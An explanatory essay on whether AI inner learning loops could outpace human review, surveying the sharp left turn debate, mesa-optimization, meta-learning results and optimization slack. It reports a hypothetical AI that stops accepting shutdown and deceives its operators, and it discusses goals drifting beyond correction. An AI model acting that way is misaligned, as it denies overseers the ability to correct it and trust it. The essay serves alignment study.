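# Relative speed of AI inner learning loops and human review cycles

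## The two loops and the question of their relative speed

Natural selection built the human brain slowly, by making the gene variants of people who left more descendants a little more common in each generation. Human knowledge and technology then advanced much faster. People made stone tools a hundred thousand years ago and now make nuclear weapons, with what Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, calls "basically the same brains". They learned physics from one another, far too quickly for genetic change to keep up. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, expect AI to repeat this pattern. An AI system, or a research process that AI runs, might learn so much between human checks that the checks no longer steer it.

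"Basically the same" describes brain size well and brain shape less well. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, studied casts of the inside of the skull from 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils. Brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago. Shape kept changing gradually, and the rounded form of present-day brains appeared only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, according to Archaeology Magazine's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, in *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018), interprets this as a change in how the brain is organized and possibly in how it works. So selection was probably still changing the brain when people were making those stone tools. But farming, writing and physics all appeared within the last 35,000 years, or about 1,750 generations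 of twenty years each, and the puzzle is much the same over that shorter span.

### Outer and inner loops

Two processes of improvement have shaped humans, one running inside the other. The *outer loop* is the slower process that selects or corrects a learner. For humans it is natural selection, and one turn takes a generation. The *inner loop* is the faster learning that happens between the outer loop's corrections, such as when a child learns a language and later a trade. Genes produce a brain that can learn and that finds certain things rewarding, such as sweet food. If a person then learns a habit that is bad for reproduction, selection does not correct it during their lifetime. Selection acts only through the number of descendants people leave, so the effect appears in the next generation's genes.

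The inner loop can therefore come to serve something other than what the outer loop selects for. People who use contraception, for example, pursue their own aims with a brain that selection shaped for leaving descendants. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced technical terms for the AI version of this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their "base optimizer" is the training procedure, which searches for a network that scores well. A "mesa-optimizer" is a network found by this search that itself searches among possible plans or outputs, using its own objective. They illustrate the pair with evolution and the human brain, but add in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to live up to intense scrutiny. "Inner loop" is a looser term than "mesa-optimizer" because it requires only that learning goes on between corrections,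 whether or not the learner contains anything like a goal.

AI has more than one such pair, and they are easy to confuse. Developers train a neural network by *gradient descent*, which adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) in many small steps to reduce a measured error. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, describes a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The inner algorithm chooses moves based on the screen, and the outer algorithm, gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it plays better. Gradient descent here corresponds to natural selection in the human case. But Byrnes prefers a different mapping, in which the program code corresponds to the genome, the training run corresponds to a lifetime of learning, and the engineers take the place of evolution. In that mapping, gradient descent is the inner loop, and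 the outer loop consists of people deciding what to train, test and release.

The Pac-Man example does not include two other inner loops. A system may keep learning during use, by storing memories and skills or by changing its weights after release. AI systems may also do part of the research that produces better AI systems. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison with evolution but still names AI research by AI as one way capabilities could rise fast. He thinks another is an AI that seeks out its own training data, for instance by gathering and analysing new biological data in a cycle much faster than human science.

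| Case | Inner loop | Outer loop | One correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Learning within lifetimes, and the culture that passes it on | Natural selection | One generation's differences in numbers of descendants |
| A network in training | Whatever the network works out while it handles a task | Gradient descent | One adjustment of the weights |
| A training run | Gradient descent | Developer review | A decision to change, continue or stop the training |
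| A system in use | New memories, stored skills or changed weights | Developer review | A decision to retrain, restrict or withdraw the system |
| Automated research | AI systems propose experiments, run them and build on the results | Review by human researchers | A decision to accept, redirect or stop the work |

Whether the inner loop of AI is fast or slow depends on the row. A single training run contains a vast number of weight adjustments, so gradient descent looks like a very frequent outer loop in one row and a very fast inner loop in the next.

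### The sharp left turn

The best-known version of the expectation that AI will follow the human pattern is the "sharp left turn", which Nate Soares described in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He claims that at some point an AI system's capabilities will spread to domains far outside its training, and that its alignment will not spread with them. He pictures a system that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering.

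To show how this could catch developers unprepared, Soares invents a team called OpenMind. It trains systems in many games and simulated worlds, where they learn to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. They also learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system starts to generalize far beyond the training worlds. Its training against convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and it begins to deceive the operators where that is useful.

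Soares argues that training leads more reliably to good thinking than to the goals developers intend, because good thinking has a common structure. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a learner tends to arrive at them wherever it starts. Nothing comparable leads it to the intended goals. As Byrnes reconstructs the argument, a learner can find out from the world whether its beliefs are true and its plans work, but not whether things are good or bad. Soares adds that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to stay in operation, which works against whatever training taught it about shutdown. He concedes that humans have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee these difficulties and adjust the training.

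Soares does not count the steps in the two loops, and in a footnote he separates his claim from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly redesigns itself. The comparison of speeds comes in with the human example. Pope describes a common form of the argument, in which evolution built an inner learner much faster than itself, and gradient descent will likewise create something inside the AI that gains capabilities faster than gradient descent can put them there. This version depends heavily on the *speed ratio*, the number of inner learning steps, or the amount of inner progress, per outer correction. When the ratio is high, the learner has already moved into situations that nobody considered when they shaped it by the time a correction arrives. Developers working with a low ratio meet each new ability while it is still small and can test whether good behaviour came along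 with it. Pope puts the human ratio at around a billion brain updates per generation and argues that AI training contains nothing like it, so the human case is no guide.

A high ratio does not require a sudden event, though the word "sharp" suggests one. If a system improves by 1 percent a day on some measure, its developers would call that gradual, but if they check it only once a year, they will find it about 38 times better each time, since 1.01 to the power of 365 is roughly 38. A system that doubles its score every day improves much faster, but someone who checks it every hour will see a gain of only about 3 percent each time. Byrnes, who expects a sharp left turn, guesses that it will be more gradual than a single training run and may take a couple of years. Whether that is slow enough depends on what the people in the outer loop do during that time.

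### Four questions that "speed" runs together

When people argue over whether AI will outrun its developers, they may be asking how many steps the inner learning loop takes between two human corrections, or whether what the AI learns persists. They may also be asking whether human reviewers can detect and correct a fault, or whether work stops until the review is done. The answers to these questions can differ for the same system.

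Steps and corrections both vary greatly in size, so counts of them are hard to compare. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses how unlike the two outer loops are, although the book itself presses the analogy with evolution. Natural selection could add only a few bits per generation, all of which had to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent calculates, for each new batch of text, how a small change in each of billions or trillions of parameters would have affected the error. A thousand batches can therefore teach a network much more than a thousand generations can write into the genes. This means that the same ratio, such as a million inner steps per correction, would have very different implications for natural selection and gradient descent.

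When speed is measured by progress instead of steps, a figure for how fast a learner improves is of little use without the period over which it was measured. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared rates of change in human technologies with those in animal bodies and found that both look faster when measured over shorter intervals. Cultural change was still faster than biological change after he accounted for this and for the generation times of the species.

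A fast inner loop also achieves little without *carry-over*, which means that what it learned survives into the next learner or session. Other animals also learn within their lifetimes far faster than their genes change, but in Pope's account what each generation learned is lost when it dies. Humans use culture to pass on a fraction of what they learn, and he attributes the human take-off to this rather than to a sudden improvement in the brain. Byrnes thinks that someone also has to tell the good ideas from the bad, and that the good ones have to accumulate. In January 2025 he judged that publicly available AI models could accumulate knowledge only within a single context window (the text a model can take into account at once) or through further training.

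For AI, carry-over is partly a design choice. A chatbot that solves a problem and keeps no record of it starts the next conversation where it started the last. If its developers add a file of notes that it reads at the start of every session, it learns at the same speed within a session, but useful tricks and bad habits can now persist between sessions. Learning can also carry over between versions. Byrnes suggested in 2021 that developers might preserve an AI's store of knowledge each time they edit the learning algorithm, because relearning everything would cost too much.

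What the outer loop can detect and change also matters. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for machine learning, mainly because people can deliberately shape the training. Byrnes makes a related point by replacing evolution with an imaginary designer who leaves her humans alone for 100,000 years. Developers need not be so absent, but even those who check often can miss what a model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its score is the same either way. Checking that score more often, even after every training step, would not show which it had learned. The difference appears only in a maze with a blue door and some red objects.

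Whether work waits for review is a separate question. In *blocking review*, work must pass a check before it continues. For example, an inspector must pass an apprentice electrician's wiring before the plasterer may close the walls. If the apprentice becomes ten times as fast, the wiring goes in sooner, but the plasterer still has to wait for the inspector. A bad joint ends up behind the plaster only if the inspector overlooks it. In *after-the-fact review*, someone checks the work while it goes on or after it is done. Suppose the plasterer doesn't wait and the inspector tours the houses on Fridays. An apprentice who wires one house a week leaves at most one faulty house for the inspector to open up, but an apprentice who wires ten may leave ten and spend the week practising the same mistake.

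Speed can still do harm under blocking review, though less directly. If an inspector has to check ten houses a week in the same working hours, each inspection is shorter and misses more. The builder, whose plasterers are idle while they wait, may also start to question whether every house needs an inspection.

People keep learning while natural selection acts on them, but AI developers can make a system wait for review, and sometimes they have practical reasons to. In 2021, Byrnes considered a case in which each run of an inner learner took weeks or months to reach general competence. He thought it highly implausible that programmers would wait years while an automated outer loop edited the learner one slow step at a time. He expected them to examine the result of each run, form hypotheses about it and try out changes in small tests. Such a run could contain an enormous number of inner steps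 and still be followed by human review before anything else happened. In the opposite arrangement, an agent could pass a strict check before release and then rewrite its own notes after every task, while someone read a sample of them once a month.

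## The speed ratio between evolution and lifetime learning

Pope calculates his figure of around a billion brain updates per generation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, so one brain makes about 1.26 billion updates for each one made by natural selection. Pope then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a person learns enters the culture that later generations inherit. That is equivalent to about 126,000 updates per generation, and he concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

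The share of what they learn that people pass on is a guess, and the speed ratio is proportional to it. If people pass on only one part in a million, culture is about 1,300 times faster than genetic evolution. The two would be equally fast if people passed on one part in 1.26 billion. So culture is faster even if the guess is badly wrong, but nobody can say by how much.

The ratio depends more on how many brain updates are equivalent to one evolutionary update. Pope counts them one for one. He thinks that even this favours evolution, because the brain probably gets more out of each update. But each evolutionary update draws on the lives and deaths of a whole population, while he counts the updates of a single brain. That brain also spends much of its 20 years learning things its parents already knew, such as how to walk, talk and recognize faces, and those updates add nothing to the culture.

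Perreault's measurements give a far smaller gap. He collected 573 rates of change for artefact dimensions, such as the thickness of pots and the length of spear and arrow points, and 503 for the bodies of animals. In the model he fitted to these rates, a typical artefact dimension changes by about 42 percent over 1,000 years and a typical animal dimension by about 6 percent. As a rate, cultural change is a little under six times faster. Over a year it is only 1.5 times faster, and over a month there is no difference. This doesn't refute Pope, because an artefact's dimensions are a poor guide to what its makers knew, and measuring arrowheads would miss the invention of the rifle. Perreault also suspects that archaeologists miss the fastest changes, which are hard to distinguish from one people replacing another. Still, a ratio of learning steps can be enormous while the visible results differ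 by much less.

### Learning that used to be lost

Pope uses the ratio to explain why human progress accelerated so abruptly, and his explanation can be put in simple algebra. If one unit of knowledge is what evolution adds in one update, an individual learns L units in a lifetime, where L is about 1.26 billion. After n generations, an adult in a species without culture has n + L units, n from its genes and L from its own experience. L is the same in every generation because each newborn starts learning from nothing, so the species gains only one unit per generation.

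If the species passes on a fraction f of what each generation learns, an adult has roughly n + L + fLn. With Pope's numbers, the species gains about 126,000 units per generation, although no individual brain learns any faster. In Pope's view, brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, and the abruptness came from removing a bottleneck.

Pope argues that AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove. They put their computing power into a single big model, because experience has shown that this is the best way to gain capability. They do not train millions of tiny models, delete them all and then make one slight change to the design. They can also tune the training process on small models first. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some aspects of performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all the tuning together took as much computation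 as the final run. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025), a later restatement of his argument, likens present training to "a single, continuous lifetime".

Developers train each new model from scratch, but this wastes less than it seems to because each leading model uses several times more computation than the one before. If the factor were ten, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 percent as much computation as the newest one, so even perfect reuse of that work would be a modest gain.

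### Three conditions for a repeat

Pope writes that AI would take a sharp left turn by the human mechanism only if a developer built an inner learner whose own objective does not refer to human values, gave it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer loop, and let it run without supervision or intervention. Similarly, the brain evolved with reward and prediction signals that do not refer to reproductive fitness. Pope compares building such an AI to fitting a car with landmines as hubcaps. He advises anyone who fears having done so by accident to look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer optimizer does.

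His evidence that nobody would choose such a ratio comes from meta-learning, in which researchers train a network to be good at learning. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method called MAML that has an explicit outer and inner loop. The outer loop looks for a set of starting weights, θ, from which the network can learn any of a family of tasks in a few steps. For each task i, the inner loop starts from θ and takes one or more steps of gradient descent on a handful of examples:

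θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the error on task i (not the L of the previous section) and α is the size of the step. The outer loop then tests each adapted network on fresh examples of its task and shifts the starting weights so as to reduce the total error after adaptation:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The next round starts from the new θ, and the adapted weights are discarded, much as what Pope's animals learn in their lifetimes is lost. In one experiment, the tasks were sine waves with different amplitudes and phases. After this training, a network could fit a new wave from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it could infer the other half.

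According to Pope, MAML used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop than in the outer one, and later work showed that nearly all of the inner-loop computation was unnecessary. In that work, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues switched off the inner updates for every layer of the network except the last. When the network had to sort images into five unfamiliar classes after seeing five examples of each, it scored 61.5 percent, against 63.1 percent with the full inner loop. With one example of each, it scored 46.7 percent, against 46.9 percent. The outer loop had already found features that worked for all the tasks, and the inner loop hardly changed them.

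Pope's claims go slightly beyond these results. He also says the inner loop can be removed entirely, but this holds only after training. When Raghu and colleagues removed it during training too, the score with five examples fell to 43 percent, no better than that of a network with random features. Their simplified method made each training iteration 1.7 times faster on average, which cuts the time by about 41 percent rather than removing nearly all the computation. The ratio of inner to outer steps also depends on whether one counts steps per task or across tasks. For every outer step, they trained with five inner steps on each of 4 or 16 tasks, or 20 or 80 inner steps in total.

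A further result suggests that the inner loop matters more when new tasks are unlike the training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, a variant of MAML that freezes the last layer during the inner loop, so that the network has to adapt its features to each task. BOIL did better than both MAML and the simplified version when the new tasks came from a different domain. Pope is probably right that developers would gain nothing from a billion inner steps per outer step in training of this kind. But a sharp left turn is supposed to happen far from the training tasks, where the case against the inner loop is weaker. Results from small image classifiers are also weak evidence about later models that use long chains of thought.

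Pope's count also leaves out that a slow outer loop can make the inner one faster. Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulated this in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, using networks that learned which attributes belong to which plants and animals. Each network trained briefly and received a score. The next generation started with the best scorers' pre-training weights, with random changes. After 4,000 generations, the networks still did poorly at the task after brief training. But when trained for longer, they mastered it in 148 passes through the data, while networks that had not evolved needed 1,597.

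One of the two eLife reviewers accepts that the evolved networks had a hidden structure that sped up later learning. The other asks for a comparison with networks that go through the same training and random changes without selection, since selection may have contributed little. Both also question how new the method is, which one calls very close to MAML, and how much the result depends on the chosen settings. The simulation therefore doesn't show how much evolution sped up human learning, though it does illustrate why the value of a brain update need not be fixed.

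### Whether an explained event is still evidence

Pope concludes that if people understand why humans took a sharp left turn, and the cause is absent from AI development, they have no reason to mention evolution at all when they forecast the speed of AI progress. He imagines a car maker called EVO-Inc. whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company fit them with landmines. Other car makers, he says, can learn practically nothing from its record.

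Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons, because the exact mechanism rarely carries over. He adds that if EVO-Inc. had come to dominate the market and built the world's best cars, that would be worth knowing for anyone who trusts companies to notice obvious dangers. He also imagines a history in which civilization took millions of years of steady progress to get this far and people consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible. He thinks it would be crazy not to expect something different from AI in that case, so the history that did happen must count as evidence too.

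Pope replied that an event supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes the event more likely. Soares's argument therefore requires the human take-off to have been likely if learning systems have a general tendency toward such turns, and unlikely otherwise. Pope thinks it was almost certain either way, given how much lifetime learning could accumulate. He considers the alternative history close to impossible.

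Someone might start with even odds on the general tendency and believe that it would have made the take-off certain. If the take-off was also certain without the tendency, the odds stay even, as Pope says. If the take-off had only a one-in-four chance without the tendency, the odds rise to four to one. Mowshowitz granted that a sufficiently inevitable outcome would be no evidence, but he did not think the take-off was that inevitable. The dispute about evidence therefore depends on how likely the take-off in human history was without the tendency.

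Mowshowitz also disputes the three conditions. He argues that an inner learner is just as dangerous if nobody created it deliberately, and he sees no reason to require a ratio of billions when it would be enough for the learner to be better at whatever matters. He also thinks the outer loop only has to be too weak, not absent. Natural selection, for instance, has never stopped acting on human culture. Monastic communities reproduced poorly, which limited their size. Mowshowitz thinks selection kept culture fairly well aligned with reproductive success while culture changed slowly, but does so much less well now that culture changes quickly relative to a human lifetime. If so, correction weakens gradually as the ratio rises, with no special threshold at a billion to one.

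Pope answered that his list covers only ways of repeating the human mechanism, and that he never claimed it covers every way AI could go wrong. A developer could therefore avoid all three mistakes and still have an inner loop that outpaces the people who review it. In his own criticism of Pope, Byrnes puts more weight on the lack of correction than on speed.

### The dispute about culture

Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, places the account of human history on which Pope relies somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong". He argues that passing on what a parent has learned is so useful that animals evolved many ways to do it. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through the environment in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal performs an action and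 when it watches another perform it. These make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain, and Kulveit thinks they could be a channel for a great deal of learned behaviour. He finds it suspicious that animals with such a channel would have missed out on an enormous benefit.

Pope answered that these channels were already full. A young beaver that inherits a dam has a better start than one that does not, but its own young will inherit a dam and nothing more. In the algebra above, the dam adds a fixed amount to what every generation has, while the term fLn grows only if each generation can add to what it received. Kulveit replied that imitation could carry far more than monkeys pass on, so something else must limit what they pass on, most likely the burden of passing on more.

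Kulveit suggests that culture was a new kind of process, not just a wider channel for passing on information. People copy techniques, habits and stories from one another. Once these could spread faster than they died out, a second evolutionary search began. It ran across many brains at once and continued when individuals died, and it found fire, symbolic language and trade. To show how this differs from Pope's account, Kulveit imagines a world in which our ancestors gain a 50 percent fitness advantage by repeating a specific 128-bit string exactly (about as much information as sixteen typed characters). They might have had ample capacity to pass the string on for a million years and gained nothing until somebody found it.

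The traits of living people do not show which account is right. Human children learn much more from adults than young chimpanzees do, but roughly ten thousand generations of selection within a culture have shaped those children. Their talent for learning may be a result of culture as much as its cause, so it is not good evidence of what their ancestors could do before that selection. If the brain was still changing shape until 35,000 years ago, as the fossil skulls suggest, L may also have been growing, and better brains may explain some of what Pope attributes to accumulation.

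Kulveit concludes that people understand the human case too poorly to draw firm lessons from it for AI, though he thinks culture, if anything, makes sudden jumps look more likely. He also doubts that AI training wastes as little as Pope believes, because GPT-4 in 2023 retained nothing a user had explained to it once a new chat began.

Accumulation still mattered, because people who each had to start from nothing would never have arrived at physics, whatever set culture going. Pope later wrote that his explanation needs the reserve of lost learning to have been necessary for the take-off, and that many other things may have been necessary too. That claim is easier to defend, but it weakens his answer to Mowshowitz. If the take-off needed several other things, it was not almost certain in advance, and the fact that it happened may be some evidence of a general tendency after all.

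### Two routes to fast progress

Pope sees two ways AI could still advance very quickly: by doing AI research and by refining its own training data. Both are feedback loops that run across many training runs.

In the first, progress would accelerate sharply around the time when AI contributes more to the research than humans do. Pope expects a smaller jump than the human one, because no unused resource a billion times larger is available. He also thinks developers can study the process on existing systems before it becomes dangerous. Mowshowitz asks why the jump should be small if AI systems as good as human researchers could work at machine speed and in many copies. He expects a few years in which AI speeds up the work, followed by some months in which humans are mostly out of the loop, which he considers sharp enough. Pope replies that speed alone does not make a sharp left turn, which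 also requires a sudden gain in generality and a breakdown of alignment.

Pope expects alignment to hold up on this route. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capability, and predicts that none of the 88 possible pairs would clash catastrophically. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. If developers gave the model a system for looking up text, they might have to adjust the settings of this training, but Pope thinks ordinary engineering would be enough. He makes an exception for methods that rely on the details of a model's internal structure, since a new design could change those details. He urges researchers to test randomly chosen pairs. Mowshowitz objects that the list covers systems of roughly similar ability, and he expects the techniques to fail when ability rises well beyond that.

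The second route worries Pope more, because he thinks a model gets its values and goals mainly from its training data. He expects that replacing one variant of gradient descent with another would hardly change how nice a language model is, whereas different training texts can change it a great deal. When AI systems choose or write those texts, errors can feed back into later training and move a system away from human values. Pope acknowledges that this route is also the more similar to human culture.

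Pope described the cycle in his exchange with Mowshowitz. A model produces many outputs, a judge picks out the better ones, and the next model trains on the selection. The judge may be a person, another model, or a program that runs the output and scores it. Each round produces a more capable model as long as the judge can tell better outputs from worse ones. This can go on for a long time in chess, where the rules determine who won, or in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. In most fields, Pope expects the scores to eventually diverge from real quality. Mowshowitz adds that each new model would inherit the judge's flaws, and he expects those flaws to grow with each round.

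Pope still considers the risk manageable. Training a model to behave a certain way in one situation mostly affects its behavior in similar situations. He also doubts that a model can get far in a new field without new data from it, which may require experiments. He is less confident about the indirect effects that build up when future models train on the outputs of current ones. Developers had already begun doing this by 2023. In Constitutional AI, one of the eight alignment techniques on his list, a language model rewrites texts and then trains on its own revisions.

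## Whether missing correction matters more than speed

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to offer detailed lessons, but he thinks a better analogy still supports the sharp left turn. He invents one in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. A demigod called Ev, who is intelligent but not omniscient, designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to behave in ways that spread their genes. She gives them brains that learn throughout life and built-in drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food that grows with hunger. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people who care where Jupiter is in the sky, who take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, and who explore video game worlds without leaving the house.

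Ev never gave people a direct desire to spread their genes. If she had, Byrnes says, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. The omission did little harm in her tests, because the drives she did give them led to roughly the right behaviour in the only surroundings they knew. It mattered more as people gained the power to change those surroundings. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, because the learners themselves create the unfamiliar situations in which their design stops producing the intended results. Ev's wasps and trees sometimes surprise her too, but usually because the climate has changed or a new species has arrived. Byrnes expects that another 100,000 years of human history would shock her even more. The problem is therefore not limited to the one-time start of culture that Pope explains.

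Byrnes summarizes a reply by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans have not gone extinct and that most still want children. He answers that whether Ev's project failed depends on what she wanted, which the story leaves open. If medicine one day replaces DNA with a sturdier molecule, she might be pleased or horrified, and he claims only that she would be surprised. A reader of his post objected that much has survived the change, since people still avoid injury even though cars have replaced the old dangers. The same reader expects an AI to keep a strongly trained rule against killing people. The objection has some force, because developers care about some behaviours far more than others, and they cannot work out which ones will change from a general expectation of surprise.

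Ev's humans learn no faster than real ones, but unlike in real history, nobody corrects them at all. The story therefore separates how quickly the learner improves from how rarely anyone corrects it, which the speed ratio combines. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope also includes a lack of supervision among his conditions for a repeat of the human case. Pope and Byrnes therefore agree that an absent corrector is dangerous, but they disagree about whether AI developers will be absent.

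### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

Byrnes argues that open-ended progress has three ingredients: generating ideas or variants, selecting the better ones, and accumulating them so that later ones can build on them. In evolution, mutation generates variants, survival selects among them, and the genome accumulates the results. In science, researchers propose ideas, reject those that fail, and record the rest in textbooks. Byrnes says Pope addresses only the first ingredient. As Byrnes reads him, Pope argues that humans pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals and that language models already resemble humans in this, so no comparable jump lies ahead. Byrnes replies that an AI that only generates and transmits ideas needs a person to weed out the bad ones, or nonsense will spread. He adds that a group of AIs with all three ingredients could go as far beyond present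 knowledge as present knowledge goes beyond that of ancient Egypt.

The charge is only partly fair. Accumulation is central to Pope's account of culture, and his article gives selection less attention, but Byrnes himself quotes Pope on the need to tell better outputs from worse ones. Byrnes thinks this still leaves out that judgment can improve without any outside source of right answers. Mathematicians built modern mathematics without proof-checking software, and those who spend years on it get better at sensing which ideas are plausible. A group of them locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics.

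The inner loop is harder to measure because an AI with good judgement could learn a lot between two reviews while doing few new experiments or training runs. One of Pope's two routes to fast progress is an AI that gathers its own data, which might suggest that developers could follow its progress by counting its experiments and training runs. Byrnes calls that view "complete nonsense". Some scientists get much more out of each measurement than others, and a great deal of published data has yet to be analysed well.

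In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing conjecture. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), over ten days in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory, and solutions to a series of problems in combinatorics. These results make his remark out of date but don't settle his question about judgement. In mathematics a program can select correct results perfectly, but nothing comparable exists in law, military strategy or running a business. VentureBeat adds that human researchers still set the agenda, provide the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results. People therefore still do part of the selecting, even in mathematics.

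### Whether people will supervise more closely than Ev did

AI developers have tools that Ev did not use during her 100,000 years on Mount Olympus. Byrnes takes this objection seriously and divides the tools into those used before release and those used to supervise the system while it runs. Before release, developers can test a system in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm, and use interpretability methods to examine its internal workings. Byrnes favours both but doubts that they can give high confidence. He has seen plenty of human behaviour and can look into at least his own mind, yet he is still radically uncertain about what humanity will become. An AI that runs a company has to keep working out new things in new fields, and nobody can predict what those will be. Byrnes thinks the relevant comparison is with how a person's values change over decades, rather than while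 answering one question.

He calls supervision during use "a bigger deal". It includes spot checks, interpretability tools that run alongside the model, and corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to accept correction and shutdown. He grants that the situation is different if people supervise AI much more closely than Ev supervised humans. Pope and Beren Millidge, whose case he summarizes, add that it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one. An AI could therefore learn preferences about things that nobody can do yet, and ask when it is unsure. If people also take part in nearly every step, they can revise their instructions whenever a discovery creates new options.

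Byrnes agrees that people used language models in this way in early 2025, and he was glad of it. But he thinks they had to, because the models could not select and accumulate ideas on their own. Once an AI can, people will no longer need to work this way, so he thinks it is a mistake to assume that current practice will continue. He applies this to plans for having AI do alignment research. He thinks better tools may well make researchers, say, 50 percent more productive, but that AI would need all three ingredients to make them ten times as productive or to replace them. Researchers would then have to build the more dangerous kind of AI before it could help them make such AI safe.

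That explains why close supervision might lapse, but a developer can still require human review after the work no longer depends on it, and accept the delay. If supervision does lapse, the AI's motives have to stay sound without it. Byrnes asks whether an AI that uses its full powers of discovery on an assigned technical problem might also use them to rethink its own goals. He calls the situation "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". Developers may improve on Ev by giving an AI an explicit goal, but the goal would have to survive unlimited further learning without correction. He knows of no historical precedent for that and leans towards pessimism.

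Even a supervisor who stays may not understand enough. Another reader suggested asking an AI what would happen under a given plan and leaving the value judgement to people. Byrnes replied that the AI would still have to decide which consequences were relevant and which comparisons to draw. If people judge well but only the AI understands the plans, the way it presents the options will largely determine what they approve. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes a milder gap of this kind, in which he expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in 372 new AI papers, if and when they understand them. Software can confirm that a proof is correct long before anyone understands the idea behind it, so a correct verdict may not help the supervisor anticipate what comes next.

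Supervisors of AI can use a model's written reasoning, a source of information that natural selection lacked. In the comments on Pope's article, one reader asked whether very long chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, already come close to meeting his three conditions. Another replied that training can respond to the contents of that reasoning, whereas evolution cannot encode an organism's observations in its offspring's genes. This second reader expected developers to give up the advantage eventually, because human language is not the best medium for every problem.

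In the discussion of his own post, Byrnes concedes that it would "definitely eliminate" sharp-left-turn problems, as he defines them, if AIs always had basically the same concepts, powers and ways of thinking as their human supervisors and the supervisors continuously re-aligned them. He considers this assumption dubious, and he adds that other problems could remain, such as an alignment method that fails for unrelated reasons or people who fail to coordinate. The assumption requires much more than frequent checks, because the supervisors also have to keep up with what the AI understands. However, he presents it only as a sufficient condition and does not show that anything weaker would fail.

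### Optimization slack

Byrnes made this concession to a reader who had proposed framing the problem in terms of "optimization slack", an idea that *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* later developed. Slack is the freedom an inner learner has before the outer loop corrects it, and it consists of a gap in time, information and causal influence between learning and feedback. Ev's absence is an extreme case. In these terms, the dispute over evolution is about how much slack AI training allows. The post's guess is that there is very little when a model gets human feedback on every output, and an immense amount when a system can modify its own learning process and choose its own data.

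Nobody has a settled way to measure slack. Byrnes asked what would control it in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, or in o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The reader answered by comparing two reinforcement learning methods. Temporal-difference learning updates its estimates after small steps, while Monte Carlo methods wait until the end of an episode, such as a game, and so leave more room for drift. But the reader was still looking for a precise definition. AlphaZero shows why one is hard to find, since its feedback on winning is perfect but none of it comes from a person who has examined what it learned.

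The post suggests measuring either the number of unsupervised internal computations between rewarded actions or the causal distance between a training signal and the parts of the system it changes. It also proposes an experiment that gives one agent frequent feedback and another sparse feedback, then compares how well each one's alignment carries over to a new situation. A commenter doubted that the answer would settle the debate. People on Pope's side would concede if there were a lot of slack, but they think there is little. Even a small amount would not reassure those on Soares's side, because they also question whether people can and will do anything about it.

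### How long a fault lasts

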